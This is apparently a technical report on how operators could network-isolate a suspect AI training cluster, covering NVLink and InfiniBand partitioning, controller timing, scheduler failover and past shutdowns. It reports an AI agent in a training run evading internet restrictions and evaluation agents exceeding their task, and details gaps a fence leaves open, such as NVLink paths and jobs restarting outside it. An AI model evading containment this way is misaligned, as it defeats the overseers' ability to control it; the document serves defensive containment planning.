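The Infra Controller can make these changes for a cloud provider, but only on GB200 servers. If a tenant's private network has a default NVLink partition, the controller doesn't let anyone reassign the GPUs of a running server in that network. An operator using NVLink partitions as part of a fence would therefore have to set them up before jobs start.

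### When a fence has to cut inside a rack

Fencing off a cluster usually doesn't require changes to NVLink. NVLink cannot carry traffic to other racks, so if the suspect cluster fills whole racks, blocking its frontend, storage and backend connections is enough to isolate it.

NVLink becomes a problem when the cluster uses only some of a rack's 18 servers. Suppose a suspect run has nine of them, another job has the other nine, and all 72 GPUs are in the default NVLink partition. If the operator closes every Ethernet and InfiniBand port on the suspect run's servers, their GPUs are still connected over NVLink to the other job's GPUs, whose servers are still online. At 900 GB/s in each direction, one GPU could send all 288 GB of its memory across in about a third of a second.

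Using that path would require a program on the other servers to share memory with the suspect run. Servers normally need permission to do this, and NVIDIA advises that the controls in the job scheduler and in IMEX, the service that coordinates memory sharing between servers, are often sufficient. But those controls depend on software, some of which runs on the servers themselves. They may be adequate for keeping ordinary jobs apart, but they protect less well against an intruder with full control of several servers in the rack.

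If the two jobs belong to different customers, a partition boundary may already separate them, because NVIDIA allows one NVLink domain to hold several tenants' partitions. Two jobs from the same AI company are more likely to share a partition. In that case, fencing the whole rack is usually the quickest safe choice, though it also cuts off the other job. With enough warning, the operator could first checkpoint that job and restart it in another rack.

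## How quickly can a fence go up, and has it been done?

With suitable software, an operator could probably fence off a cluster's InfiniBand network in little more than a minute. Cloud providers that rent whole GPU servers already make the same kind of change whenever a server passes between customers. In an emergency, noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer.

There is no published case of an emergency fence around a running frontier training cluster, though an AI company could have built or used one without announcing it. The closest published cases are a planned enclave, halted AI jobs, and academic supercomputers that staff closed to their users.

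### Moving a server between customers

NVIDIA's Infra Controller, the software that manages servers for cloud providers, keeps a database of how each server's networks should be set up. This is called the desired state. Background programs compare it with the real networks and correct any differences. NVIDIA describes how this works on InfiniBand, where partition keys decide which ports can communicate:

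1. Someone updates a server's entry to say which partition each of its InfiniBand ports belongs to. The controller checks that the partitions exist and belong to the right customer, then saves the entry.
2. Every 60 seconds by default, a background program reads the actual partition memberships from UFM, the InfiniBand management software, and compares them with the saved entries.
3. If a port lacks a key it should have, the program tells UFM to add it. If a port has a key it shouldn't have, the program tells UFM to remove it.
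4. After making any change, the program runs again about one second later. If the memberships now match, it marks the server's InfiniBand settings as synchronized.

A change therefore waits up to 60 seconds for the next comparison, or 30 seconds on average, plus the time UFM takes to apply it. In 60 seconds, an 800 Gb/s card on the backend network could send 6 TB at full speed, a third of the 18 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. The interval between comparisons is an ordinary setting, so an operator preparing for emergencies could shorten it, though this would mean querying UFM more often.

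A full pod has 288 servers, so the operator would need a script to update all their entries. If the script took several minutes, any server still in the storage partition could relay data for the others.

The controller handles Ethernet and NVLink in a similar way. According to NVIDIA, each server has a status for each of the three networks, and each status is true only when that network matches the desired state. An overall status is true only when all three are. When a customer first rents a server, the controller doesn't mark it as ready until every network the customer requested has the right settings.

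These statuses would show an operator putting up a fence which network has not yet changed. But they only show whether the network matches the database. If the operator forgot to take a server out of the storage partition, its status would be "synchronized" even though the server could still reach storage.

### Why emergency changes must go through the controller

If an engineer removed a server's partition key by hand in UFM, the fence would last a minute at most, because the controller would restore the key at the next comparison.

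NVIDIA also provides an emergency command that removes a server from its InfiniBand partitions outside the normal process. The same thing would presumably happen after that command unless someone also changed the desired state. Operators should test this in advance, because this is the command an engineer would use under pressure.

If an intruder broke into UFM and gave a fenced server its old key back, the controller's automatic correction would remove the key at the next comparison. The controller also counts the servers that have keys they shouldn't, and NVIDIA tells operators to investigate immediately if that count is above zero.

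An intruder with a customer's credentials would be harder to deal with. NVIDIA leaves it to customers to create partitions and assign servers to each one. The intruder could therefore ask the controller to put a fenced server back in its old partition, and the controller would treat this as a normal request. The operator should suspend those credentials before changing the partitions.

Two other limits affect how an operator would build the fence:

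- The controller removes keys only within the ranges of key numbers it manages. If someone once added a server to a partition outside those ranges, that membership stays until an operator finds it in UFM.
- Nobody can delete a partition while a server still uses it. To close a shared partition, the operator has to take the servers out of it first.

If UFM is unreachable, the operator can still change the desired state, but the change doesn't take effect on the network until the connection returns. In that case, the operator would have to shut switch ports instead.

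### Releasing a server is a poor way to fence it

Releasing a server ends its rental and cuts it off from the customer's networks. The controller deletes the rental record only after the server's DPUs, the network cards that enforce the rules on the frontend, have returned to the operator-only network. It does not wait for confirmation from every other network, so the server may still have its InfiniBand keys at that point.

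This is safe enough for routine business. The controller keeps an alert on the server until UFM confirms that all of the server's ports have left their old partitions, and no other customer can use the server while the alert is active. The alert is less useful to an operator who urgently needs to know that a suspect server has stopped communicating.

Forced deletion, which an operator might use in an emergency, gives even less assurance. By default, the controller asks UFM to remove the server's keys and deletes the record without waiting for the DPUs. NVIDIA warns that this does not confirm that a DPU has stopped forwarding the customer's traffic, so the server could disappear from the operator's records while its frontend connection still worked. An operator can make the controller wait for the DPUs, but NVIDIA notes that this also has limits.

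Keeping the rental in place and changing only the server's network settings would be better. The operator could then watch the status of each network and test the fence by trying to send traffic across it.

### A planned enclave on Isambard-AI

FRIDGE, a British research project, has put a secure enclave inside a shared AI supercomputer. Engineers planned the enclave and set it up before any job ran in it.

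The enclave is for researchers who work with medical records and other sensitive data. They normally use a "trusted research environment", in which staff control who can log in and what data can leave. Many of these environments run in commercial clouds. FRIDGE lets such an environment use a supercomputer's GPUs while the environment's staff keep control of the data, the jobs and the users.

Watson and colleagues deployed FRIDGE on Isambard-AI in 2026. They first reserved a group of servers in the job scheduler so ordinary users' jobs could not run there. They then set up those servers with Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers, along with modified drivers for Slingshot, the supercomputer's high-speed network.

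FRIDGE's design divides the enclave into two networks. The access network takes in requests and holds approved software. The isolated network does the computing and has no direct connection to the public internet. A proxy passes requests from one to the other.

The servers still share the Slingshot network with the rest of the machine, so the enclave needs two kinds of network isolation. Kubernetes network policies keep its ordinary traffic away from other tenants. Those policies don't control RDMA traffic, so each job also gets its own Slingshot virtual network. Data stays on encrypted drives inside the reserved servers, which avoids a shared storage system but limits how much the enclave can store.

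Parts of this setup would be hard to add in an emergency. Isambard-AI's servers start from a system image that engineers cannot modify while it is running, so Watson and colleagues had to build a new image containing the modified drivers. A server would presumably have to restart before it could join the enclave, which would stop any job on it. They also worked around a feature that would have required changing the switches, which they considered undesirable on a supercomputer in daily use.

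They then tested whether the Slingshot isolation worked:

- Two containers on the same virtual network could communicate, both on one server and across two servers.
- When the engineers changed the virtual network number on one side, communication stopped.
- A third container tried to listen in, using the virtual network number and access details of one of the others. The driver refused to give it a connection.

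The isolation had no measurable effect on speed. Small messages between servers took about 3.11 microseconds in Kubernetes, whether or not the isolation was on. Without Kubernetes they took 2.22 microseconds, so Kubernetes added 40% to the delay. Large messages reached the network's full 200 Gb/s in all three setups.

Watson and colleagues also ran a model with 405 billion parameters on two servers with four GPUs each. With isolation on, the model produced text about three times as fast as it did in the supercomputing center's recommended setup. They attribute the speedup to other improvements they had made by accident, so it is not evidence that isolation speeds anything up. A test on two servers is also weak evidence of how isolation would work in a training run on thousands.

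Jobs that use Slingshot run with broad privileges on their servers, which Watson and colleagues say undermines the isolation. Each network card can support only three isolated containers at a time. Finished jobs kept their virtual networks until someone deleted the job records, which gradually used up the supply of networks, so the engineers set the records to expire automatically.

### Job halts at OpenAI and AISI

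OpenAI has stopped frontier training runs in an emergency, but it halted the jobs rather than fencing off the cluster. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that in September 2026, an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. The pause ended on October 1.

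Before the incident, OpenAI assumed in its safety case (its documented argument that the work was safe) that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, which is a good reason to test a fence before depending on it. OpenAI says its strongest models now continually test the containment.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. This restriction is permanent, so nobody has to set it up in a hurry, but it closes only one route out of the cluster. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically, without waiting for a human decision, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

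For other problems, OpenAI relies on Control Room, which it says also covers data processing and the parts of training and evaluation where a model acts as an agent. Control Room's 35-second limit for halting a job's output is shorter than the Infra Controller's default interval, but it is measured only from when someone decides to intervene.

After its earlier pause following the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, before it reviewed individual workloads. The company says meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

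The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after AI agents with internet access took actions against real people that went beyond their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It reported the incident in August and resumed most evaluations around October 1, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

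### Supercomputers closed after a wave of break-ins

In May 2020, intruders broke into many academic supercomputers in the UK and elsewhere in Europe. Some of the machines kept computing after staff closed them to users, so those responses came closer to a fence than OpenAI's halts did.

In May 2020, the UK's national supercomputer for academic research was ARCHER, at the University of Edinburgh. On May 11, its operators disabled access after finding that someone had exploited its login servers. They announced that running or queued jobs would continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020).

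Closing the logins blocks less than a fence does. It keeps users and intruders from connecting in the normal way, but it doesn't necessarily stop a program already on the machine from sending data out.

Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) report in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that the service stayed offline until May 21. They put ARCHER's utilization at 80% in May, compared with 83% in April and 82% in June. The closure took up about a third of May, so either the machine kept running jobs during much of the closure or the figure excludes the time offline.

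Reopening ARCHER took much more work than closing it. Staff reset every user's password and login key, changed the administrators' credentials, restored the local file systems to their state before the break-in and scanned the others for compromised files. The user resets raised self-service account requests from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

Operators also took offline Isambard, a British supercomputer older than Isambard-AI, although they had no evidence that the intruders had got in. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that the machine kept running its jobs until a Wednesday morning, when staff deleted the remaining ones and began installing security updates.

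Other centers have since closed logins as a precaution. Heidelberg University announced in April 2026 that it had disabled all the login servers of the Helix supercomputer (*HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*). A week after Helix reopened, the University of Innsbruck closed two systems to users for four and a quarter hours while staff dealt with a Linux vulnerability. The systems lost no jobs, according to the university's *LEO & LCC3* (2026).

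### Nineteen hours to the first cut

Davenport led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 attacks and gives a timeline for Balena, the university's 3,000-core supercomputer, in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026).

| Time (May 2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 11, 23:23 | The supercomputer's manager forwards a warning about ARCHER |
| Tuesday 12, 13:36 | Staff start working on the problem together |
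| Tuesday 12, 16:16 | The IT security manager reports that one account has onward access to Balena |
| Tuesday 12, 18:04 | The system administrator recommends stopping outgoing access |
| Tuesday 12, 18:07 | Davenport authorizes a temporary stop |
| Wednesday 13, 14:40 | The administrator concludes that intruders have compromised Balena |
| Wednesday 13, 15:07 | The IT security manager agrees |
| Wednesday 13, 15:27 | The administrator tells users that Balena is offline |
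| Friday 22, 15:19 | Balena returns to service |

Davenport took three minutes to approve the first cut, but the warning had arrived almost 19 hours earlier. The next day, 47 minutes passed between the administrator concluding that Balena was compromised and users learning that it was offline. A faster network controller would have saved very little of this time.

Some of the delay came from ordinary problems. The university had no security incident plan for its supercomputer, and the manager who forwarded the warning was on paternity leave. The email had a weak subject line. On Wednesday morning, Davenport discovered that the mail system had been marking all the incident emails as spam.

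The warning had also traveled slowly between organizations. ARCHER's operators heard about the attack from the British branch of Cray, the company that built the machine. Cray's British staff had heard from their German colleagues, who had heard from the supercomputing center in Jülich. Universities that weren't on the British centers' mailing lists were even worse off.

The intruders may have been active for more than a week by the time Bath stopped outgoing access. Staff later treated May 3 as the start of the attack and required everyone who had used Balena between then and May 15 to change their password.

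Balena stayed offline for almost nine days. The administrator tried to rebuild it with a newer version of its operating system but ran into trouble with the file system, so the team updated the old version instead. They still didn't know which flaw the intruders had used to gain full control, so they couldn't be sure the update had fixed it.

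## What happens to the training run inside the fence?

A training job can keep running for hours or even days if the fence encloses all of it. If the fence splits the job, the job usually fails within about ten minutes, because the GPUs on each side need gradients from the other.

### Closing the frontend

If a cluster's storage is on the frontend network, closing that network stops the run from reading new training data or saving checkpoints and logs there. Running out of data is the least urgent of these problems. At ten seconds per step, a run with batches of 16 million tokens (64 MB) reads about 550 GB of text a day, so a single 4 TB drive could hold a week of the run's text. Images and video take up far more space.

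The servers may already hold the data they need in memory. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. At the start of a session, each server spent about 25 minutes loading some 200 GB from storage into its memory. After that, training read all its data from memory, and storage traffic fell almost to zero between checkpoints. The longest session lasted more than nine days.

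The first missed checkpoint comes much sooner. In the main phase of training, the run saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes, so a cut at a random moment would come, on average, about 67 minutes before the next save. Each server copied its share of the checkpoint into a buffer in ordinary memory before sending it to storage, so the GPUs could probably continue training while the write waited, at least until the next checkpoint needed the same buffer. A simpler program might stop with an error at the first failed save, or leave all the GPUs idle while it waited for storage.

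A process that is waiting for network storage can be hard to kill. The *Slurm Troubleshooting Guide* from SchedMD, which develops the Slurm job scheduler, explains that a kill signal may take effect only when the read or write finishes. In a 2022 SchedMD support case, *Job not ending with signals*, Slurm sent the signal and stopped trying about 60 seconds later. An operator who wants to stop the run as well as fence it should therefore try to stop it before the next checkpoint is due. Otherwise some servers may need a reboot, which erases their memory.

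Losing the logs also means staff outside can't see whether the model is still training. Power readings through the management network would give them a rough idea.

Even if the run survives its missed checkpoints, a hardware failure will eventually stop it. The Solar Open run averaged 56 hours between abnormal stops, and Meta's Llama 3 run, on about 16,000 GPUs, averaged 3.1 hours between interruptions. If failures are random, the chance of getting through a given day without one was about 65% for Solar Open and about 1 in 2,300 for Llama 3. Meta's figures are more than two years old, but clusters have grown since, and Lablup cites an estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every half hour. Behind a closed frontend, a run of that size would probably last hours at most.

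### Keeping storage open

If the cluster can still reach storage but not the outside world, the run can keep loading data and saving checkpoints. It can also restart after a failure if the scheduler is inside the fence. The Solar Open cluster would have suited this kind of partition because its GPU, storage and management traffic used three physically separate networks.

A restart also depends on several small services that a running job rarely needs:

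- **Name lookup:** A user quoted in SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* found that Slurm refuses to start if it can't look up the name of every server in its configuration file.
- **Login:** Programs that are already running usually keep their permissions, but new logins may fail, including those of staff trying to repair the cluster.
- **Clocks:** Server clocks drift slowly without a time server. This would probably cause trouble only after days, when login systems might start to reject requests with the wrong time on them.
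- **Software downloads:** A spare server may not have a copy of the job's software, and would need to fetch it.

Licensing problems can also keep a run from restarting. After technicians replaced hardware in the Solar Open cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licenses, so the affected servers couldn't rejoin the pool. The job needed 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, and automatic restarts failed for hours because too few were available. The team later switched to floating licenses, which servers usually obtain from a shared license server. If that server were outside the fence, the same problem could return.

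Reinforcement learning runs may depend more on outside machines. They train a model on its own attempts at tasks, so if the machines that host those tasks are outside the fence, the run soon has no new attempts to train the model on.

### How a scheduler can restart the job outside the fence

If the scheduler is outside the fence, it loses contact with the servers inside and treats them as broken. It may then start a second copy of the suspect job on other servers while the original keeps running inside the fence.

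According to SchedMD, Slurm by default marks a server as down after 300 seconds without a response. AWS's *Scenario 3* explains that if a cloud server disappears while running part of a job spread over several servers, the job fails and Slurm puts it back in the queue unless the user has turned this off. In SchedMD's 2018 support case *Job gets killed after requeue because of down node*, Slurm lost contact with one server in a job using 10,240 processors and restarted the job on a completely different set of servers.

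In *Jobs canceling when nodes become unreachable*, a May 2026 thread on a Slurm mailing list, an operator complains that Slurm sometimes cancels jobs instead of requeuing them when their nodes become unreachable. For a suspect run, cancellation would be safer than requeuing.

Kubernetes can also create a second copy. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* explains that when servers lose contact with the Kubernetes control system, their containers keep running because the order to stop them can't get through. Kubernetes waits 40 seconds before it considers a server unhealthy and another five minutes before it marks the containers for removal. It then starts replacements on healthy servers.

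A zone is a group of servers that the operator has labeled as belonging together. In AWS's version of Kubernetes, fencing off a small part of a zone is more likely to produce a second copy than fencing off most of it, because Kubernetes normally treats the loss of at least 55% of a zone's servers as a wider network fault and starts no replacements. But if an entire zone becomes unreachable while others stay healthy, Kubernetes does start replacements in the others. AWS tested this with ordinary services on default settings, so a training job may behave differently.

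An operator should therefore turn off automatic restarts for the suspect job before closing the frontend. Lifting the fence could end the run and destroy evidence in its memory, because containers that Kubernetes has marked for removal keep running only until their servers reconnect.

If a server reboots while the fence is up, Kubernetes can't tell it which containers to run. They stay off until the connection returns.

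### Cutting the backend through a job

Closing the backend links around a job doesn't directly affect its gradient exchange if all its GPUs are inside the fence. If some are outside, the next exchange across the fence stalls within seconds.

With the default settings in NVIDIA's NCCL library, a broken InfiniBand connection returns an error after at least 34 seconds. PyTorch, a framework many developers use to write training programs, ends the affected process by default when it detects such an error. The GPUs waiting for that process can't finish their exchange either.

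Some GPUs with working connections may be waiting for others that have stopped. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017, updated 2026) gives a default limit of ten minutes for NCCL operations. After that, PyTorch aborts the operation and crashes the process, because GPU work runs in the background and a program that continued after a failed exchange might compute with corrupted data.

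An operator who wanted a job to wait through a short fence instead of crashing would have to raise both limits in advance. NVIDIA allows an InfiniBand timeout setting of up to 31, which is about 2.4 hours per attempt. But the job would then take much longer to detect ordinary failures, and it might crash anyway. In *How to set NCCL timeout to infinity*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user set the PyTorch limit to ten days and the job still crashed.

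Cutting the frontend network between the job's servers can also stop GPUs from setting up new backend connections. NVIDIA says NCCL retries a failed setup connection for about 60 seconds by default. Cutting the frontend at each server's card is therefore riskier for the run than cutting it at the pod's uplinks, which leaves the frontend working inside the pod.

### From the cut to the crash

The table puts these defaults on one timeline for a case where the operator cuts everything at once, the fence splits the job, and the scheduler is outside the fence. In practice, the job would use Slurm, Kubernetes, or sometimes both.

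| Time after the cut | What happens | Which cut causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | The next gradient exchange stalls | Backend, through the job |
| At least 34 seconds | NCCL reports a failed connection and PyTorch ends the process | Backend, through the job |
| 40 to 50 seconds | Kubernetes marks the server's status as unknown | Frontend |
| About 60 seconds | NCCL gives up on a new setup connection | Frontend, between the job's servers |
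| 5 minutes | Slurm marks the server as down and may requeue the job | Frontend |
| About 5 minutes 40 seconds | Kubernetes may start replacements outside the fence | Frontend |
| 10 minutes | PyTorch aborts any exchange that is still waiting | Backend, through the job |
| At the next checkpoint | The save fails or waits | Storage |

The 40-second figure is from AWS. Kubernetes' *Node Status* gives a default of 50 seconds, which would delay the replacements by another ten.

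The backend rows don't apply to a job entirely inside the fence. The scheduler may give up on the job after five minutes even though the job is still training normally.

### How the 504-GPU cluster recovered from failures

A fence interrupts the training run deliberately, but resuming the run takes much of the same work as recovering from a hardware failure. Lablup recorded 17 failures on the Solar Open cluster in 55 days. Five were NVLink errors, the most common identified type.

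A more detailed count found 21 failures. In ten of them, an error code from the GPU driver immediately identified the faulty server and the time of the failure. The other 11 had no such code, which made it hard to find the cause automatically. Some servers slowed down without failing, and staff noticed only when they compared training speeds between sessions.

Once a session restarted, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. Median total downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic retries resumed training. In the 17 manual recoveries it was 3.3 hours, and the longest took 53 hours, partly because some failures happened at night or on weekends.

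Many restart attempts never reached training. Only 13 of 104 manually started sessions did. Four of 12 series of automatic retries succeeded, and in one series the job failed 30 times in a row. Lablup says the unsuccessful series used 35 GPU-hours. But it also puts this at 2.7% of total training time, so it seems to mean 35 hours of the whole 480-GPU job, or nearly 17,000 GPU-hours.

This is only one cluster, and its hardware was new at the time. Still, it suggests that an operator who stops a run behind a fence shouldn't assume the run will restart on the first attempt.

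### The cost of an unannounced stop

Suppose a run uses 10,000 GPUs and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A stop at a random moment comes, on average, 15 minutes after the last save. The run loses the work done since then:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.25\ \text{hours} = 2{,}500\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

The restart probably wastes more GPU time than the lost progress. If loading took 31 minutes, as on the Solar Open cluster, the GPUs would spend another 5,200 GPU-hours waiting. A downtime of 3.3 hours would waste 33,000 GPU-hours, more than 13 times the lost progress. Every hour that the fence itself keeps the run from training adds 10,000 GPU-hours.

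Saving more often reduces the loss from any sudden stop, including one caused by a fence. A standard formula, the Young/Daly model, balances the time spent saving against the work lost to failures. If $\delta$ is the time a save takes and $M$ is the average time between failures, the best interval is

$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

On the Solar Open cluster, a save took about 18 seconds in the main phase and $M$ was 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The team saved about a third as often and lost an average of 59 minutes of progress each time a session ended abnormally.

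Scaling Meta's failure rate to the 10,000-GPU run gives about five hours between failures. If each checkpoint takes 30 seconds to save, the best interval between checkpoints is about 17 minutes. An unannounced stop would then lose about 1,450 GPU-hours on average instead of 2,500.

### Warning the job before the cut

Operators can avoid most of the lost progress by saving a checkpoint first. Lablup reports that when operators stopped sessions shortly after a checkpoint, they lost only three to six minutes of work. Unexpected failures late in the checkpoint interval wiped out two to three hours of work.

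How much GPU time an announced stop saves depends on how fast the storage is. At the nearly 1 TB/s that Aurora reached, writing an 18 TB checkpoint would take about 20 seconds, or 56 GPU-hours for the 10,000-GPU run. At 40 GB/s, the Solar Open cluster's average during saves, it would take seven and a half minutes, or 1,250 GPU-hours, which is half of what an unannounced stop would lose.

An intruder could do a lot of damage in that time. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 TB, and the rest of an 18 TB checkpoint is other training state. Two 100 Gb/s links could carry all the parameters out in 80 seconds. If someone may be copying the model, saving 2,500 GPU-hours is a poor reason to wait. A warning also alerts anyone who controls the job that a cut is coming.

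The job may not get a useful warning. Slurm can signal a job before removing it to make room for another and give it time to finish, but according to SchedMD, this grace period is zero by default. Even with a longer grace period, the training program has to be written to save a checkpoint when the signal arrives.

Writing the checkpoint to shared storage leaves that path out of the cluster open. Some checkpoint formats can also run hidden code when a program loads them, and the job might overwrite an older checkpoint that investigators would prefer to keep. At a minimum, the operator should prevent other jobs from loading the new checkpoint and protect older checkpoints from changes.

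If the whole job fits inside the fence, it is better to close the outside connections first and then tell the run to save to its own drives. This preserves the run's recent progress without delaying the cut. Spread over 2,500 four-GPU trays, an 18 TB checkpoint is 7.2 GB per tray, which a modern server drive can write in seconds. The training program must be able to save locally and receive the command after the frontend closes, either through the management network or from a scheduler inside the fence. If a tray's drive failed, its part of the checkpoint would be lost unless another tray held a copy.

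If investigators later decide they can't trust anything the run did after a certain point, they will have to restart from a checkpoint saved before that point. The fresh checkpoint may still be useful as evidence, but it won't save any GPU time.

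## What happens to the other workloads in the data center?

If the suspect cluster has its own switches, partitioning only that cluster should barely affect other workloads. Jobs that share its switches are more likely to be disrupted, and services that depend on something inside the partition may fail outright. Other workloads can also be disrupted if the operator disconnects shared equipment by mistake, or if a very large job stops so suddenly that it disturbs the power supply.

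### What the cluster shares with its neighbors

In NVIDIA's design for cloud providers, one Core POD serves up to 64 GPU pods. Isolating one pod directly affects 1,152 GPUs, but a mistake in the Core POD could disrupt the 72,576 GPUs in the other 63 pods. The Core POD also contains what NVIDIA calls the utility cluster, which the operator needs to start the data center.

Some of the other workloads don't use GPUs. NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide* mentions databases, load balancers and business applications that run on ordinary servers in the same building.

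The table shows how fencing off one pod would probably affect each shared service, and which mistakes or side effects would harm neighboring workloads.

| Shared service | Effect of a fence around one pod | What would harm the neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Spine switches | Intact | Shutting down a shared spine |
| Storage | Less load while the fence is up | Shutting down the storage switches |
| Control servers and scheduler | Extra load from servers that seem to have failed | Restarting the suspect job on servers the neighbors need |
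| Login, name and time services | Intact | Running one of these services inside the fence |
| Edge firewall | Intact, with one more rule | Shutting it down, or blocking too many addresses |
| InfiniBand subnet manager | Extra queries from programs that have lost connections | Leaving the only subnet manager on the fenced side |
| Power | A sudden drop in demand if the job stops | A voltage disturbance, or switching off a shared panel |
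| Cooling | Less heat to remove if the job stops | Cutting off the cooling controls |

Removing the fence may put more load on shared services than putting it up did. While the fence is up, the switches drop the cluster's requests before they reach the storage or login servers. When it is removed, programs on 288 servers may all try to reconnect at the same time. The operator can avoid this surge by reconnecting the servers in batches.

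Partitioning the cluster may also cause storage problems. On some shared file systems, if a server becomes unreachable while holding a lock on a file, other servers have to wait until the system's timeout for that server expires.

A company's own cluster has far fewer control servers than a cloud provider's, so each one matters more. NVIDIA's *Management Servers*, part of the manual for a SuperPOD, specifies two login servers for the Slurm scheduler and three for Run:ai, which shares GPUs among teams. All five connect to both the in-band management network and the storage network. If an operator shut down the whole in-band network to isolate one team's job, every team could lose access to the scheduler. The operator should also check these servers for data leaks, because an intruder who controlled one might be able to pass data between the two networks.

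### A pod with its own switches

A pod with its own leaf and spine switches on both networks is the easiest to isolate without affecting other workloads. The traffic between its GPUs never enters the switches those workloads use, so they lose only their connections to the pod when its uplinks are closed. They may run slightly faster, because the pod no longer competes with them for storage.

The main network risk to other users is that the scheduler may restart the suspect job on other servers, where it would compete with their jobs for bandwidth.

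### Jobs on the same switches

Routing tables and partition keys control where a training job's packets can go, but not how much bandwidth they use. If the job keeps running inside its partition, its gradient traffic still passes through the spine switches it shares with other jobs and slows those jobs as much as before.

Jobs on shared switches can slow each other down, especially when the links between racks are oversubscribed. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) cites a report from Alibaba that congestion slowed up to 36.1% of jobs in the company's clusters. The paper also simulates a cluster of 1,024 GPUs whose racks had a quarter of the bandwidth needed for every GPU to send data out at full speed. Jobs took 26% longer on average than without congestion, even with software that chose routes to reduce it.

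Congestion depends on where the scheduler places jobs. A job that fits in one rack sends nothing through the spine. When a job spans several racks, its servers usually exchange gradients in a ring, each passing data to the next. Each ring sends only one large flow out of each rack, no matter how many of the job's servers are in that rack. Large models often need eight parallel rings, one for each GPU in a server.

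Suppose a rack has 16 uplinks and holds parts of three such jobs. Together they send $3 \times 8 = 24$ flows over 16 links, so some flows have to share a link. Fencing off one job doesn't reduce the number of flows while that job continues to train. If it stops, 16 flows remain, and each can have its own link.

Restarting the suspect job outside the fence would reverse this gain. Suppose jobs occupy 80% of a cluster's servers, and the suspect job uses an eighth of all the servers. With that eighth fenced off, the other jobs occupy 67.5% of the original total, which is 77% of the servers still available. If the scheduler restarts the suspect job on those servers, occupancy rises to 91%. In the simulation, the scheduler kept most jobs compact at 70% load, but at 90% it had to scatter many of them across racks, which caused much more congestion.

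Newer network equipment can nearly eliminate this kind of interference. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers while another 16 sent heavy traffic over the same network. The table gives the average time for a training step.

| Network | Job alone | With a noisy neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Ethernet | 735 ms | 1,180 ms |
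| Spectrum-X | 667 ms | 668 ms |

On the standard network, each connection normally stays on one path, so several heavy flows can end up on the same link while other links are almost idle. Spectrum-X switches choose a lightly used link for each packet. In another test on standard Ethernet, two jobs exchanged data at the same time, and the smaller job lost about 80% of its bandwidth.

NVIDIA sells Spectrum-X, so these comparisons need some caution. But Zabreyko and colleagues, who propose a cheaper alternative, also consider this approach close to ideal when the network has enough capacity for every GPU. Many operators build less capacity than that to save money.

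Spectrum-X also reduces the harm if a fence accidentally closes some shared links. With 10% of links disabled, the slowest connections lost 11% of their bandwidth, roughly in proportion to the lost physical capacity. Khashab and colleagues report that traditional Ethernet can lose disproportionately more.

### Moving the neighbors out first

Sometimes the operator can move neighboring jobs out of the way before closing shared equipment. *MonkeyTree* is a system that moves parts of a training job between servers to reduce congestion, and the same method could clear a rack before a fence goes up:

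1. The job finishes its current training step and pauses.
2. The old server copies its part of the model's state straight into another server's memory over RDMA.
3. A replacement server loads that state and rejoins the job, which resumes training.

In a test with five servers, moving one took 9 seconds, not counting the time to send the data over the network. In the simulations, half of the moves took less than 11 seconds, and the longest took 27.

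A real evacuation would probably take longer, because the test servers had only one GPU each. It also requires a job that supports this kind of move and enough free servers elsewhere. Moving a neighboring job that an intruder may have reached could spread the intrusion outside the partition.

### How one slow server can stall a network

RoCE networks usually avoid dropping packets by using priority flow control (PFC). When a switch's buffer is nearly full, the switch sends a "pause frame" back along the link the packets are arriving on, and the device at the other end stops sending.

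The pause applies to a whole category of traffic on that link, not just the connection that caused it, so a pause meant for one job can stop another. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) explains that the category is a three-bit label, which allows at most eight categories. Meta puts all its RDMA traffic in one.

Suppose server B belongs to the suspect cluster, server A belongs to another job, and both connect to the same leaf switch. If B becomes slow to accept data, the stall could spread like this:

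1. Packets for B fill the leaf's buffer, and the leaf sends a pause frame to the spine switch above it.
2. The spine stops sending RDMA traffic to the leaf, including packets for A.
3. Packets for A and B pile up in the spine, which pauses the other leaves that send to it.
4. Those leaves fill up too and pause their own servers, some of which have no connection with either job.

Pauses also divide bandwidth unfairly. According to *A Congestion-Aware RDMA Front-End for LST Advanced Camera Readout* (2026), which describes the network for a telescope camera, PFC shares capacity equally between links, not between connections. If nine connections arrive at a switch on one link and a single connection arrives on another, the single connection can get half the outgoing bandwidth, leaving less than 6% for each of the nine.

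In the worst case, several switches in a loop each wait for the next one to make room, so none can send. *DCFIT* (2020) warns that this deadlock can spread and block the whole network, and proposes a way for switches to detect it themselves.

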